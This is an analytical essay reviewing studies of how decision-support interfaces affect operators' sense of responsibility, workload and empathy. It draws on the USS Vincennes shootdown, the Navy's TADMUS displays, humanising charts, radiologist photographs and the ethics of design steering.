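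Didion and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on intuition to make people feel responsible and should encourage them to reflect. The evidence that players lacked an intuitive sense of responsibility is weaker than it looks. The second interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and neither was the player's own act, so the lack of binding doesn't clearly show that players felt detached from the result of their key press. The players' answers to the direct question were reasonable. Didion and colleagues also cite a study in which people who directed another person showed no binding for the final outcome either, so the effect may not require a machine.

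An interface can change people's sense of agency even when the task stays the same. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, by writing their own prompts, or by answering AI-generated questions. They felt the least agency and control when answering the questions. The reported statistics imply only about 12 participants, and replying to an email is very different from deciding on a missile strike. But the result is relevant to any system that reduces a professional's part in a decision to answering its questions.

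*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) studied military cadets in a setting closer to Cummings's. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of two AIs, yet the implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult situations. In the ghost game, people claimed to have caused a movement for which the implicit measure showed no agency. Self-reports and implicit measures can therefore disagree in either direction, so a change in one does not prove a change in the other.

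Sharing a decision with a machine may also reduce a person's perceived responsibility less than sharing it with a human colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a bank employee who shared a harmful lending mistake with either an AI or another employee. The 302 participants in the first study imagined being that employee, and rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a person. Three further studies found differences of 9 to 14 points, some in judgements about somebody else. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

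People might respond differently after a real mistake that threatened their job, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. The evidence is also mixed. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, cite their earlier finding that people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether a human or an AI had advised them. But neither result suggests that people shift more responsibility onto a machine than onto a colleague, even if an interface does become another member of the group, as Cummings conjectured.

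Observers' judgements may predict how a jury would react, but they don't show how the decision maker felt. Leib and colleagues found that observers held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them more. In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), observers assigned less responsibility to a biased decision maker who had used an AI, about as little as to one who had a human adviser.

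### Does feeling less responsible make people act worse?

Cummings worries that people who feel less responsible will decide less carefully. The experiments with the clearest evidence of worse conduct do not establish this link. At the end of Study 1, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about their bonus and how responsible they felt for their choices, but found no clear way to interpret the answers to these and similar questions. Participants may have cheated more with the dial because it made them feel less responsible, but they may also have misunderstood the dial or had fewer lies to tell.

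Nyilasy and colleagues measured how people assigned responsibility in an imagined case, and Friedman and Millett's students judged other people's cases. Neither study tested whether anyone behaved worse. Faas and colleagues measured both felt responsibility and performance. People whom the AI left with one option felt less responsible but chose the right action more often, because the AI had already removed the wrong ones. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how careful they were, since they had little chance to make a mistake. A better test would leave people with several options and check whether those who felt less responsible missed more of the AI's errors.

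The cadet experiment comes closer to linking felt responsibility with conduct, because it recorded both how responsible the cadets felt and what they decided about attacks. The AI's behaviour influenced both, but this doesn't show that the cadets changed their decisions because they felt less responsible. They might have changed them because they trusted the AI's judgement, which would be closer to automation bias.

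An experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* links conduct and felt responsibility more directly. One participant divided money with another and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did so gave away significantly less. People with prosocial preferences were more likely to use the AI, so selfish people choosing it more often does not explain the lower giving. This fits the idea of a moral buffer well, because people who care about fairness have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money.

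Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. They may have involved it because they believed it would share the responsibility, or they may have assigned it some responsibility afterwards to excuse what they had done. Both would count as moral disengagement in Bandura's sense. In the first case, designing the AI to seem less like a responsible agent could prevent selfish decisions, but in the second it would only remove one of several available excuses.

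## What do overload and time pressure do to judgement, and can displays relieve them?

People who feel fully responsible can still judge badly because they have too much to do. Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to check each of a computer's recommendations properly. At 30 cases an hour, the checks take 45 minutes, or 75% of the operator's time. At 45 cases an hour, they would take 67.5 minutes, or about 112%, so the operator has to shorten some checks, skip them or fall behind. An operator who checked every case in full would finish 40 an hour and end an eight-hour shift with 40 still waiting.

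Checking is likely to suffer most, because the operator can skip it and still finish the case. Suppose the operator spends 60 of the 90 seconds reading the case and entering a decision, and the other 30 comparing the recommendation with other evidence. Finishing 45 cases in an hour leaves only 80 seconds for each. Reading and entering a decision still take 60, so the comparison shrinks from 30 seconds to 20. Cutting the time per case by a ninth has removed a third of the checking. At 60 cases an hour, no time is left for checking, although the log will still record that a person approved every decision.

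Even a 75% workload may be too high, because cases seldom arrive at regular intervals. If 30 an hour arrive at random, about a quarter of all ten-minute periods will bring seven or more, which is over ten minutes' work. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance falls off once operators are busy about 70% of the time, which would put the operator with 30 cases an hour slightly over the limit.

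That threshold comes from one kind of task, and the number of missiles a person can manage depends on how automated the missiles are. The experiment also measured how well people redirected missiles, not whether they thought about who might be near the new target. An operator managing far fewer missiles than the threshold could still have no time to think about that.

### Hurry and moral choice

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, and told some of them that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry, though the groups were small. Darley and Batson doubted that the hurried students were callous. Some may not have realised that the man needed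 help, and others may have felt torn between him and the experimenter who was relying on them. An operator with a queue has a similar conflict between the current case and the cases waiting.

Overload and time pressure have had much less effect in experiments with written moral dilemmas. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, asked people whether they would harm one person to save several, while some of them had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed people down when they chose to save the larger number, but they made that choice just as often. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people in three countries for *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. Neither time pressure nor mental load changed their answers to such dilemmas or how much they gave to charity.

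David Rand and colleagues' prominent 2012 paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more to a common pool, which suggested that haste makes people more generous. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2017, they found almost no difference overall. Many participants missed the deadline, so the replication was a weak test of the effects of time pressure, but it gives no reason to expect hurried people to become either kinder or more selfish.

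Overload could still do serious harm. A written dilemma gives every relevant fact in a few lines, whereas an operator has to find the facts, remember them and notice when they change. Under pressure, people may keep their moral principles but misunderstand the situation, as the officers of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down a civilian airliner, believing they were defending their ship.

### The USS Vincennes

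On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew was watching the aircraft while fighting a group of Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had sent equipment falling around the control room. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. It was heading towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings.

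The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the investigators' finding that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, put the captain's real decision time at less than a minute, because the captain had spent most of that period dealing with the gunboats.

In the half-minute before the decision, the captain heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, when it had in fact been climbing since take-off. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the altitude was changing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. The investigation partly supports her. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude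 in real time, and the investigators recommended adding it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

But the crew's own consoles showed the altitude as a number, and it kept rising. The petty officer who called out that the aircraft was descending would have seen on his console that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. He told the investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt. Crist thought a quick look would have corrected him. That is a little unfair, since a single reading shows height but not direction, but the officer only had to watch the number change to see that the aircraft was climbing.

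A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered a different explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the petty officer was convinced that an Iranian F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit that belief. The investigators found this plausible because the ship's data tapes contradicted what several crew members remembered, and because intelligence had warned the crew to expect an attack that weekend. However, the two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody could observe what had caused the error.

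Ordinary slips could also have produced the false report. The investigators considered whether the petty officer had read out the aircraft's range, which was falling as it approached, and his listeners had taken it for altitude. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft in the area. A better display could prevent either mistake more easily than it could change a fixed belief. But even someone who expects an attack would probably misread an upward arrow less often than a four- or five-digit number.

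A less familiar design fault may have mattered more, because it affected what the crew believed from the beginning. To identify an aircraft, an operator selected it on his screen and sent a radio signal that the aircraft's equipment answered automatically. When the identification supervisor selected Flight 655, the device was set to pick up replies from the area around the airfield. That area did not move with the aircraft as it flew away, and he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The device apparently picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He attributed the reply to the airliner and reported the airliner as an F-14. The investigators recommended finding a way to make the device follow the selected aircraft automatically.

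Other accounts emphasise overconfidence in Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because they assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information. US Department of Defense investigators listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons the admiral in charge of the task force approved the decision to engage. He had no live data link to check it.

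Overconfidence helps explain why nobody outside the ship intervened, but not why the crew got the altitude wrong. Aegis's altitude figures were correct throughout, and the crew would have done better to trust them over what their colleagues said, so their mistake was close to the opposite of automation bias.

The reviewers disagreed about whether correct altitude information would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist wrote that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crist has the better argument, because the captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and then held off, which suggests that contrary evidence could still influence him. Crowe also concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable and that Iran bore the principal responsibility,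 so it suited his case if the crew's errors had made no difference.

The investigators thought that having two other ships under his command had intensified the captain's feeling of responsibility to defend his own side. None of this shows that a screen made him feel detached. An interface that only made him feel more answerable might have led him to fire sooner. He needed accurate information about the aircraft and enough time to doubt what he had heard.

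### Ten seconds to object

Cummings compares the Vincennes with the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. She dates the shootdowns to 2004, but both happened in spring 2003, and the army report she cites is also from that year.

Patriot operators worked by "management by exception", in which the system acts on its own solution unless a person objects. According to Cummings, they had ten seconds to veto it, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they admitted that they lacked training in such a complex system. Any of these could have contributed to the deaths, and she does not try to separate them. She shows that the crews faced a different problem from the officers on the Vincennes, whose equipment had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. A clearer display helps people read accurate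 data faster, but if the data are wrong, it may only make them more confident in a wrong decision, unless it also shows the data's source and reliability.

A veto can also make an operator's workload look lighter than it is. If someone has ten seconds to object in each of 45 cases an hour, the decisions take only seven and a half minutes. The operator therefore appears idle for most of the hour, despite having only a ninth of the time needed to check each case.

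### TADMUS

The Vincennes investigators recommended a study of how stress affects crews on ships with complex systems. Around the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, complained that operational tests of Aegis had left out training under stress. The navy responded to the shootdown with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which developed new displays and new training for the teams who used them.

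*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's work on displays, which began by testing experienced officers on existing equipment in demanding simulations. The officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. People suspected the same kinds of mistake on the Vincennes, but these officers were in no danger, so fear for one's life is evidently not necessary to produce them.

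The researchers also found that in 87% of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation, they matched what they saw to a familiar pattern, while in only 12% they constructed an explanation for something unfamiliar. The new display supported both kinds of reasoning. For quick recognition, it plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that the user did not have to remember them, and an arrow showed whether the altitude was rising, steady or falling. A timeline listed the responses that the rules required and when they were due. For harder cases, another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. Someone who thought an aircraft was hostile might see that this depended on assuming that it carried a weapon.

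Morrison and colleagues deliberately left most of the decision to the officers. The display included an assessment of each aircraft, but it was mainly meant to present data the ship already had in a form people could take in quickly. This is an attractive way to reduce workload because it removes memory and arithmetic from the task without removing judgement.

Eight expert teams tried an earlier version of this display, each running two scenarios with it alongside their usual equipment and two with the usual equipment alone. With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of the scenarios, though not towards the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. Officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

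The teams served as their own comparison, which makes the result fairly convincing for so small an experiment. But Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately, so nobody knows how much an altitude arrow would help by itself. They also claim that the display lowered workload, but they report no direct measure of it, only results on tactical actions, communications and the officers' opinions.

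A more serious gap, for anyone who wants to prevent another Vincennes, is that Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams attacked, or nearly attacked, a civilian aircraft. Teams scored well on the experiment's clearest measure of conduct by defending in time against real threats. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help them avoid attacking civilian aircraft, and they may well be right, but only their opinion supports this.

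### Was it the display or the training?

The last TADMUS experiment combined the display with training. In *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) compared eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The researchers could not randomly assign the 96 navy officers to the two conditions, but tried to keep the mix of specialists similar.

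A trained rater, who did not know which teams had the package, scored the first group higher for exchanging information, communicating and showing leadership. To see whether better performance had come at the price of more effort, Johnston and colleagues calculated an efficiency score for each person:

E = (team performance − individual workload) / √2

The score compares the team's performance with each person's own rating of their workload, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means the team did better than that workload would suggest. In teams with the package, only the two most senior members used the new display. They averaged 0.20, compared with −0.32 for the same two roles in the group without the package. The other four roles scored −0.05 with the package and 0.08 without it.

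Everyone on a team received the same performance score, so these differences between roles can only come from the workload ratings. The formula implies that senior officers without the new display rated their workload about 0.56 standard deviations higher than their junior colleagues did, while those with it rated theirs about 0.35 lower. Since the whole team had the training and only the senior officers had the display, the display probably contributed to their lower ratings.

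Some of the relief may instead have come from not having to share a workstation. The two senior officers in the group without the package had to share one, while those in the other group each had their own display. The training may also have been more useful to people in command than to those who reported to them.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the training, because no group had only one of them. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, an earlier plan for the research by Johnston, Paris and Smith, reports that previous experiments had shown benefits from each separately. It also mentions five teams who used the display without the training in 1998, to refine the procedure, but the published comparison leaves them out. The full TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so the researchers chose the parts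 on decision-making and teamwork and left out stress management.

The teams with the package did not decide faster. Their advantage was largest for actions that were correct but late, although the statistical support for this difference in timing is weak. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these teams worked more deliberately without finding the work harder. This is encouraging if the aim is to make users think before they act, but less reassuring for air defence, where a correct decision can come too late.

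### Doing less or seeing less

Designers can also reduce workload by automating more decisions. Cummings accepts that full automation is often best for rigid tasks that rarely go wrong, but she warns against it in changing situations because no program can cover every situation. People who mostly monitor a system lose their skills and know less about what is happening. They can also go from having very little to do to having far too much when something fails. Cummings would rather keep users involved and lose some speed, because she considers good decisions more important than efficient ones.

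Her advice works only if users have time to spare. Giving more tasks to an operator who already has 112% of a full workload will not make him more engaged, because he'll have to rush all of them. The choice looks different depending on how the 45 cases an hour reach him:

| Arrangement | Operator's work per hour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator checks every case | 67.5 minutes | He shortens or skips checks |
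| Software settles the easier half | 56 minutes | He never sees the cases it settles wrongly |
| Software settles everything unless he objects within ten seconds | 7.5 minutes | He has no time to find a reason to object |

The second row assumes that the easier cases took 30 seconds each and the harder ones 150, which gives the original average of 90. Removing the easier half then saves only 11 minutes an hour, and the operator is still busy 94% of the time. Filters often save less time than expected because the cases that software can settle safely tend to be those that took people the least time. If the software settled one in a hundred of these cases wrongly, it would make about two errors in an eight-hour day that the operator had no chance to catch.

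A system can instead help people manage their attention without removing any cases from view. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes an experiment in which 28 military personnel each completed ten simulated combat missions. They balanced performance and workload better in missions where an autonomous system prompted them to switch tasks and let them divide the work flexibly. This is a promising result from a realistic simulation, but it does not show that they would have noticed if the system had directed them to the wrong task.

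Organisations can also use up the time a system saves by giving people more decisions to make. The Maven platform could once handle 1,000 targets a day, and later 5,000. At 90 seconds each, checking 1,000 targets would take 25 hours of work, or about three people on eight-hour shifts, while checking 5,000 would take 125 hours, or nearly 16 people. If the army used the full capacity with the same number of people, the software would save them the work of finding targets but leave them a fifth of the time to judge each one.

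## Can an interface make the affected people more real to the user, and should it?

An operator with time to judge each case may still see the affected person only as a symbol or a score. A humanising display shows affected people as individuals, by face, name or story. Journalists and charities have done much of the experimentation with such displays, because they too want an audience to care about people it will never meet.

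OpenNews' *Connecting dots* describes a New York Times graphic of American military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, in which small squares form a portrait of one of the dead. A chart of US gun deaths by the design firm Periscopic uses animation and a sombre style, with a separate line for each victim, and shows how each one died and the years of life lost. Tone can matter even when a display shows no people. Cummings objected that the cartoon dog made light of the task, and a designer could address that objection without adding faces.

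*Showing Data about People* sorts these choices into seven dimensions. Four concern what the display shows: whether each person has a separate mark, how much the viewer learns about each, how many of the people in the data appear, and whether the details are real. The other three concern how lifelike the marks are, whether they are physical objects, and whether the viewer sees them near the place they refer to.

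The most elaborate design is the virtual reality prototype in *From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026). The user starts with a bar chart of suspected femicides in France in 2022. Zooming in breaks the bars into squares, one for each victim, and then turns the squares into human figures. The user eventually stands among life-sized figures of the women and can read how each one died and look around the neighbourhood where it happened. Chauvergne and colleagues studied users' reactions qualitatively, so their work shows what such a display could look like but not whether it would change a decision.

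Live video is the form that military users know best. It can disturb them, but it can also help them think about what a tactical decision might lead to, because a remote-controlled robot lets its operator look "around the next corner" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Human figures in charts

In 2017, Jeremy Boy and colleagues ran seven experiments on charts about human rights abuses. Some participants saw human figures and others saw standard charts, such as pie charts, and the researchers asked how much hypothetical money they would donate. *Human-Looking Data Visualizations Don't Boost Empathy — Yet* (Gossett, 2021) reports that Boy had expected the figures to help but found that the two kinds of chart had "very similar effects" on empathy and giving.

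Luiz Morais and colleagues suspected that Boy's figures were too generic. For *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?* (2021), they drew a separate figure for every migrant in a set of 2018 records, showing the real person's sex and approximate age. Participants had to scroll through the survivors and the dead. Two experiments, again with hypothetical money, compared this chart with a simple bar chart. In the larger one, the detailed chart raised the amount given by 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.28. This means a person who saw the detailed chart would give more than a person who saw the bar chart about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

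Physical objects did little better. *Can We Make People Care More with Data Visualizations?* (Morais, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) describes potted "plants" whose beads represented parts of real accounts of sexual harassment. People who saw the plants felt slightly more than people who saw an ordinary chart, but the two groups showed no apparent difference in how much they would donate. *Abstract and Metaphoric visualization of emotionally sensitive data* reports no clear difference in viewers' empathy when harassment data was shown in a chart made of flowers rather than an abstract one.

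These results are less surprising than they seemed to the designers. Viewers learn from a silhouette only that a statistic is about people, which they already knew. In the blurring experiments, people gave less to partners whose faces they could not see clearly, but those experiments used photographs and live video of real individuals.

In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed 460 people one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long, and then let them give away any part of a real $2 bonus. People who saw photographs and stories of real individual Somalis gave $1.02 on average, those who saw charts gave $0.86, and those who saw half stories and half charts gave $0.75. Only the difference between $1.02 and $0.75 was statistically reliable.

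The low figure for the mixed video is awkward, because adding a few stories to the data is the obvious compromise. That video contained half as much about individuals, so some drop was likely, but that alone should have put the result between the other two, not below both. The gap between the mixed video and the charts could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether statistics weaken the effect of a story. Viewers of the mixed video gave less than viewers of the stories even after Lee-Robbins and Adar controlled for how upset they were, so feelings did not explain the result.

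### Photographs for radiologists

Radiologists are closer than charity donors to professionals who decide on cases all day, since they read scans of patients they rarely meet. Yehonatan Turner, a doctor at Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem, and his colleague Irith Hadas-Halpern had a photograph of each patient appear with the scan. According to Digital Health's *Patient pictures improve radiologist's care*, 15 radiologists took part and the scans came from 318 patients. Three months later, the researchers gave the radiologists 81 scans again, without the photographs, in which they had spotted an "incidental finding", meaning an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. About 80% of those findings were missing from the second reports, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

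That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the researchers chose the 81 scans. Suppose a radiologist mentions a small cyst half the time, with or without a photograph. If researchers pick only the scans in which he mentioned a cyst when he had the photograph, he will miss about half of those cysts by chance on a second reading without it. The photograph would then appear to have doubled how often he mentions cysts, even though it had no effect.

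A comparison group would solve this problem, and Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that the study had one. Some scans had a photograph only at the first reading, some only at the second, and some at neither. The 80% figure does not give the difference between these groups, which is the result that matters here. Accounts of the study also disagree about its size. AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists reports* (2008) describes 96 examinations divided at random into three groups. The Daily Herald noted that Turner had not yet submitted the work for publication. In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (2008), Turner and Hadas-Halpern were more careful than the headlines, concluding only that a photograph "may be beneficial" and asking for larger samples.

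The radiologists said they felt more empathy and that the photographs sometimes showed physical signs of disease. A doctor might therefore write a fuller report because the photograph contained medical evidence rather than because it reminded him that the patient was a person. A fuller report also isn't necessarily better. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* points out that doctors may follow up a harmless growth with more scans, more radiation and a biopsy, which also worry the patient.

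Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* reports that a later study by Guenette and colleagues found radiologists 15% less likely to recommend additional imaging when the patient's electronic record included a photograph. Turner's radiologists had made more recommendations with photographs, according to AuntMinnie. The two studies measured different things, so this is not a failed replication. But someone who favoured photographs could call either result an improvement, as greater thoroughness in Turner's Jerusalem study or as fewer needless scans in the later one.

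### More empathy, same opinions

Joshua Gubler and colleagues (2022) tested humanising media on a much larger scale, in two experiments on white residents of a conservative western US state. Prochazka, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds?*. In the first experiment, about 3,500 people watched a documentary clip about a Latino immigrant family, a clip with facts about the growth of Latino immigration, both clips, or a video about traffic. On a scale from 0 to 1, empathy for immigrants averaged 0.27 after the traffic video and 0.63 after the family clip, while the facts clip alone raised it by only 0.09.

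The family's story produced much more empathy than the traffic video but barely changed support for policies that would harm immigrants. On a similar scale, that support was 0.70 after the story and 0.71 after the video.

In the second experiment, 1,982 people read a humanising story and then learned that the immigrants in it had come either legally or illegally. Those told that the immigrants had come illegally felt slightly less empathy, but people's existing hostility to immigrants predicted their policy views far better than anything in the story did. Gubler and colleagues thought hostile people felt uneasy when a story made them sympathise with people they disliked, and that this unease cancelled out the effect of the empathy.

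Prochazka and colleagues reproduced the main results despite some coding errors, but they interpret them differently. In their analysis, empathy did reduce support for harsh policies, while the humanising clip increased that support by another route they cannot identify. They also call the influence of prior hostility on the rise in empathy negligible, because it explained only another 1.1% of the variation. But their own coefficients suggest it is not negligible, since the clip raised empathy by about 0.46 for someone a quarter of the way up the hostility scale and about 0.26 for someone three-quarters of the way up. That difference matters to an interface designer because a humanising display is most needed for hostile users.

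A decision about one stranger may be easier to influence than opinions about immigration law, which are long-standing and political. However, no participant in this research had to decide whether to harm someone, for example by approving a strike, stopping a treatment or refusing a benefit. The Somalia experiment used real donations and the radiology studies used real patients' scans, but the chart experiments mostly used imaginary money, and Gubler's participants only answered questions.

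### Whom does a face help?

Even a display that reliably aroused concern could direct it at the wrong people. Suppose one plan for a strike endangers a girl whose photograph is on file, and another endangers four labourers whom nobody has photographed. A planner who sees the girl's face may choose the plan that is likely to kill more people. One identified victim is known to attract more help than a statistic, and here the display creates that imbalance by identifying only the girl.

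Attractiveness and similarity could distort decisions in the same way. Guenette and colleagues warn that a photograph may let a doctor's personal feelings about a patient's appearance influence decisions. Lee-Robbins and Adar cite research showing that pictures of individuals can reduce support where the public tends to blame people for their own condition, as with obesity. A benefits office that showed officials the faces of claimants might make some officials kinder and others harsher.

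A designer can respond by showing everyone or no one, and by placing the options side by side. *Compassion for all* cites evidence that emotional reactions predict people's attitudes better when they consider one policy at a time, while efficiency matters more when they compare several. A planner who saw the girl and the four labourers together, with the number at risk under each plan, would be less likely to overlook the larger group. If the result for the mixed video holds up, the totals might also weaken any concern the faces aroused. That loss of concern would matter less when the planner must choose between two plans than when the planner could cancel both.

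Showing users the faces of affected people also requires collecting personal information. Chauvergne and colleagues describe a conflict between protecting victims' privacy and the ethical problem of leaving them anonymous. A targeting system that showed a name and family details for every symbol would require far more surveillance of people who may have done nothing. In a benefits office, a line stating that the claimant has two small children would convey what is at stake without revealing her race or weight, as a photograph could.

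### Distress and detachment

A display that makes victims seem more real to the user may also make the work harder to bear. Some drone crews already suffer from what they watch, and an employer who adds to their distress needs a good reason. One possible reason is that distress is a fitting response to killing someone, and a person who felt none would be missing something important. That argument justifies some distress on the day of a strike, but not months of distress for an analyst who views hundreds of files.

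Constant exposure might also make the affected people less real to the user. Lee-Robbins and Adar mention the theory that people avoid feeling compassion for large numbers of people because they find it too draining. An operator who sees 50 faces a shift could learn to ignore them to protect himself, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to detect this. It would be safer to show details about a person only when a decision is still open and the details could affect it.

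Defenders of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, raise the more fundamental objection that emotion often leads soldiers to do wrong. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement or lead to anger and frustration. Frightened or vengeful soldiers have murdered many civilians, and showing such a soldier his enemy's face would do little to restrain him. A photograph of a comrade the target had killed would humanise the comrade and make revenge more tempting.

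Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that fear and hatred cause atrocities but argue that colonial wars and genocides also involved cold, methodical killing. The perpetrators put people into a category, treated membership as sufficient reason to harm them, and divided the work so that nobody felt responsible for the whole. Their example is the Second Boer War, in which the British organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, measured success by a weekly "bag" and cleared the country of civilians. Fixed categories hide individual differences that could show that someone should not be a target, and those who kill become parts of a process and stop judging for themselves.

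Their argument is about autonomous weapons, but much of it also applies to a person who approves targets from a list. They cite the lawyer Christof Heyns's objection that the target of an autonomous weapon can't appeal to the humanity of his enemy. Someone whom an officer knows only as a set of coordinates can't make that appeal either.

The history does not show that detachment itself caused these crimes, though. Officials who organised mass killing could be calm because they already despised their victims. The history is also weak support for humanising displays, because the soldiers who cleared Boer farms could see the women and children. No one had both the duty and the power to treat the victims as individual cases.

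A designer can separate being calm from being indifferent to the facts about a particular person, though both sides conflate them. A good judge is calm but still wants to know exactly what the defendant did. An interface could support both calm and attention to the facts by showing that a man's movements also fit those of a delivery driver, or that three people sleep in the building, without choosing the picture most likely to upset the user. This answers most of Renic and Schwarz's concern about categories without raising Arkin's concern about anger. It helps less with a user who knows all the relevant facts and no longer cares about them.

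### Does steering users take away their choice?

Choosing what will move a user looks like manipulation. A designer who selects a photograph to make an officer hesitate may seem to have made part of the officer's moral decision for him. Freedom to choose is one of the usual conditions of moral responsibility, so if a display pushed users hard enough towards restraint, they might behave better but deserve less credit for it.

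The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed building morality into devices, such as shower heads that save water, so that people would need fewer moral lectures. Critics similarly objected that this threatened human freedom and dignity and would hand moral decisions to engineers. Verbeek, who described artifacts as "active mediators", answered these objections in *Materializing Morality* (2006).

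Verbeek's main reply is that technology shapes what people do whether or not anyone intends it to. Designers who refuse to think about this influence still exert it, but carelessly. He adds that limits on freedom don't always offend dignity. Few people object to the law against murder, and he sees no better reason to object to a speed bump where children play. He responds to the worry about engineers by arguing that the public should help decide which values go into designs, which is possible only once designers admit that their designs contain values.

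His first point is hard to dispute for a targeting display. The screen has to show something, and a red diamond influences the officer as surely as a photograph does. But some influences are more acceptable than others. A driver can see a speed bump and knows what it is for, whereas an officer may not realise that someone picked the saddest of six photographs. A fair requirement would be that the designer could explain the choice to the user without spoiling its effect. A rule that the screen always shows who else is in the building would easily meet that requirement, but choosing the saddest photograph probably would not.

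Designers may also need emotional pressure less than they think. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested a philosophical argument that we should help distant strangers as readily as a child drowning in front of us. Its effect on donations did not differ significantly from that of a picture of one child in need. Readers can examine and reject an argument more easily than a picture. But unlike a donor, an officer with a minute to decide does not have time to read one.

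The appeal to free choice is also weaker for professionals than for someone taking a shower. An officer or a doctor decides about other people's lives, under rules and on behalf of an institution, so he has no right to an interface that leaves his prejudices undisturbed. The people he decides about have a stronger claim to a say in the design, but the public participation Verbeek calls for will rarely include them if they live in another country or are on the other side of a war.

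### How would a designer know that judgement had improved?

Bigger donations, longer reports and fewer strikes could each be a change for the worse. Günther Anders, a German philosopher whom Renic and Schwarz quote, feared that technology lets us take part in acts that we could not approve of if we could imagine their effects. This suggests that a display improves judgement if it brings people's decisions closer to those they would approve of with the effects clearly in view. But a vivid display also influences what people approve of, so users' agreement with their own decisions is weak evidence that the display improved them.

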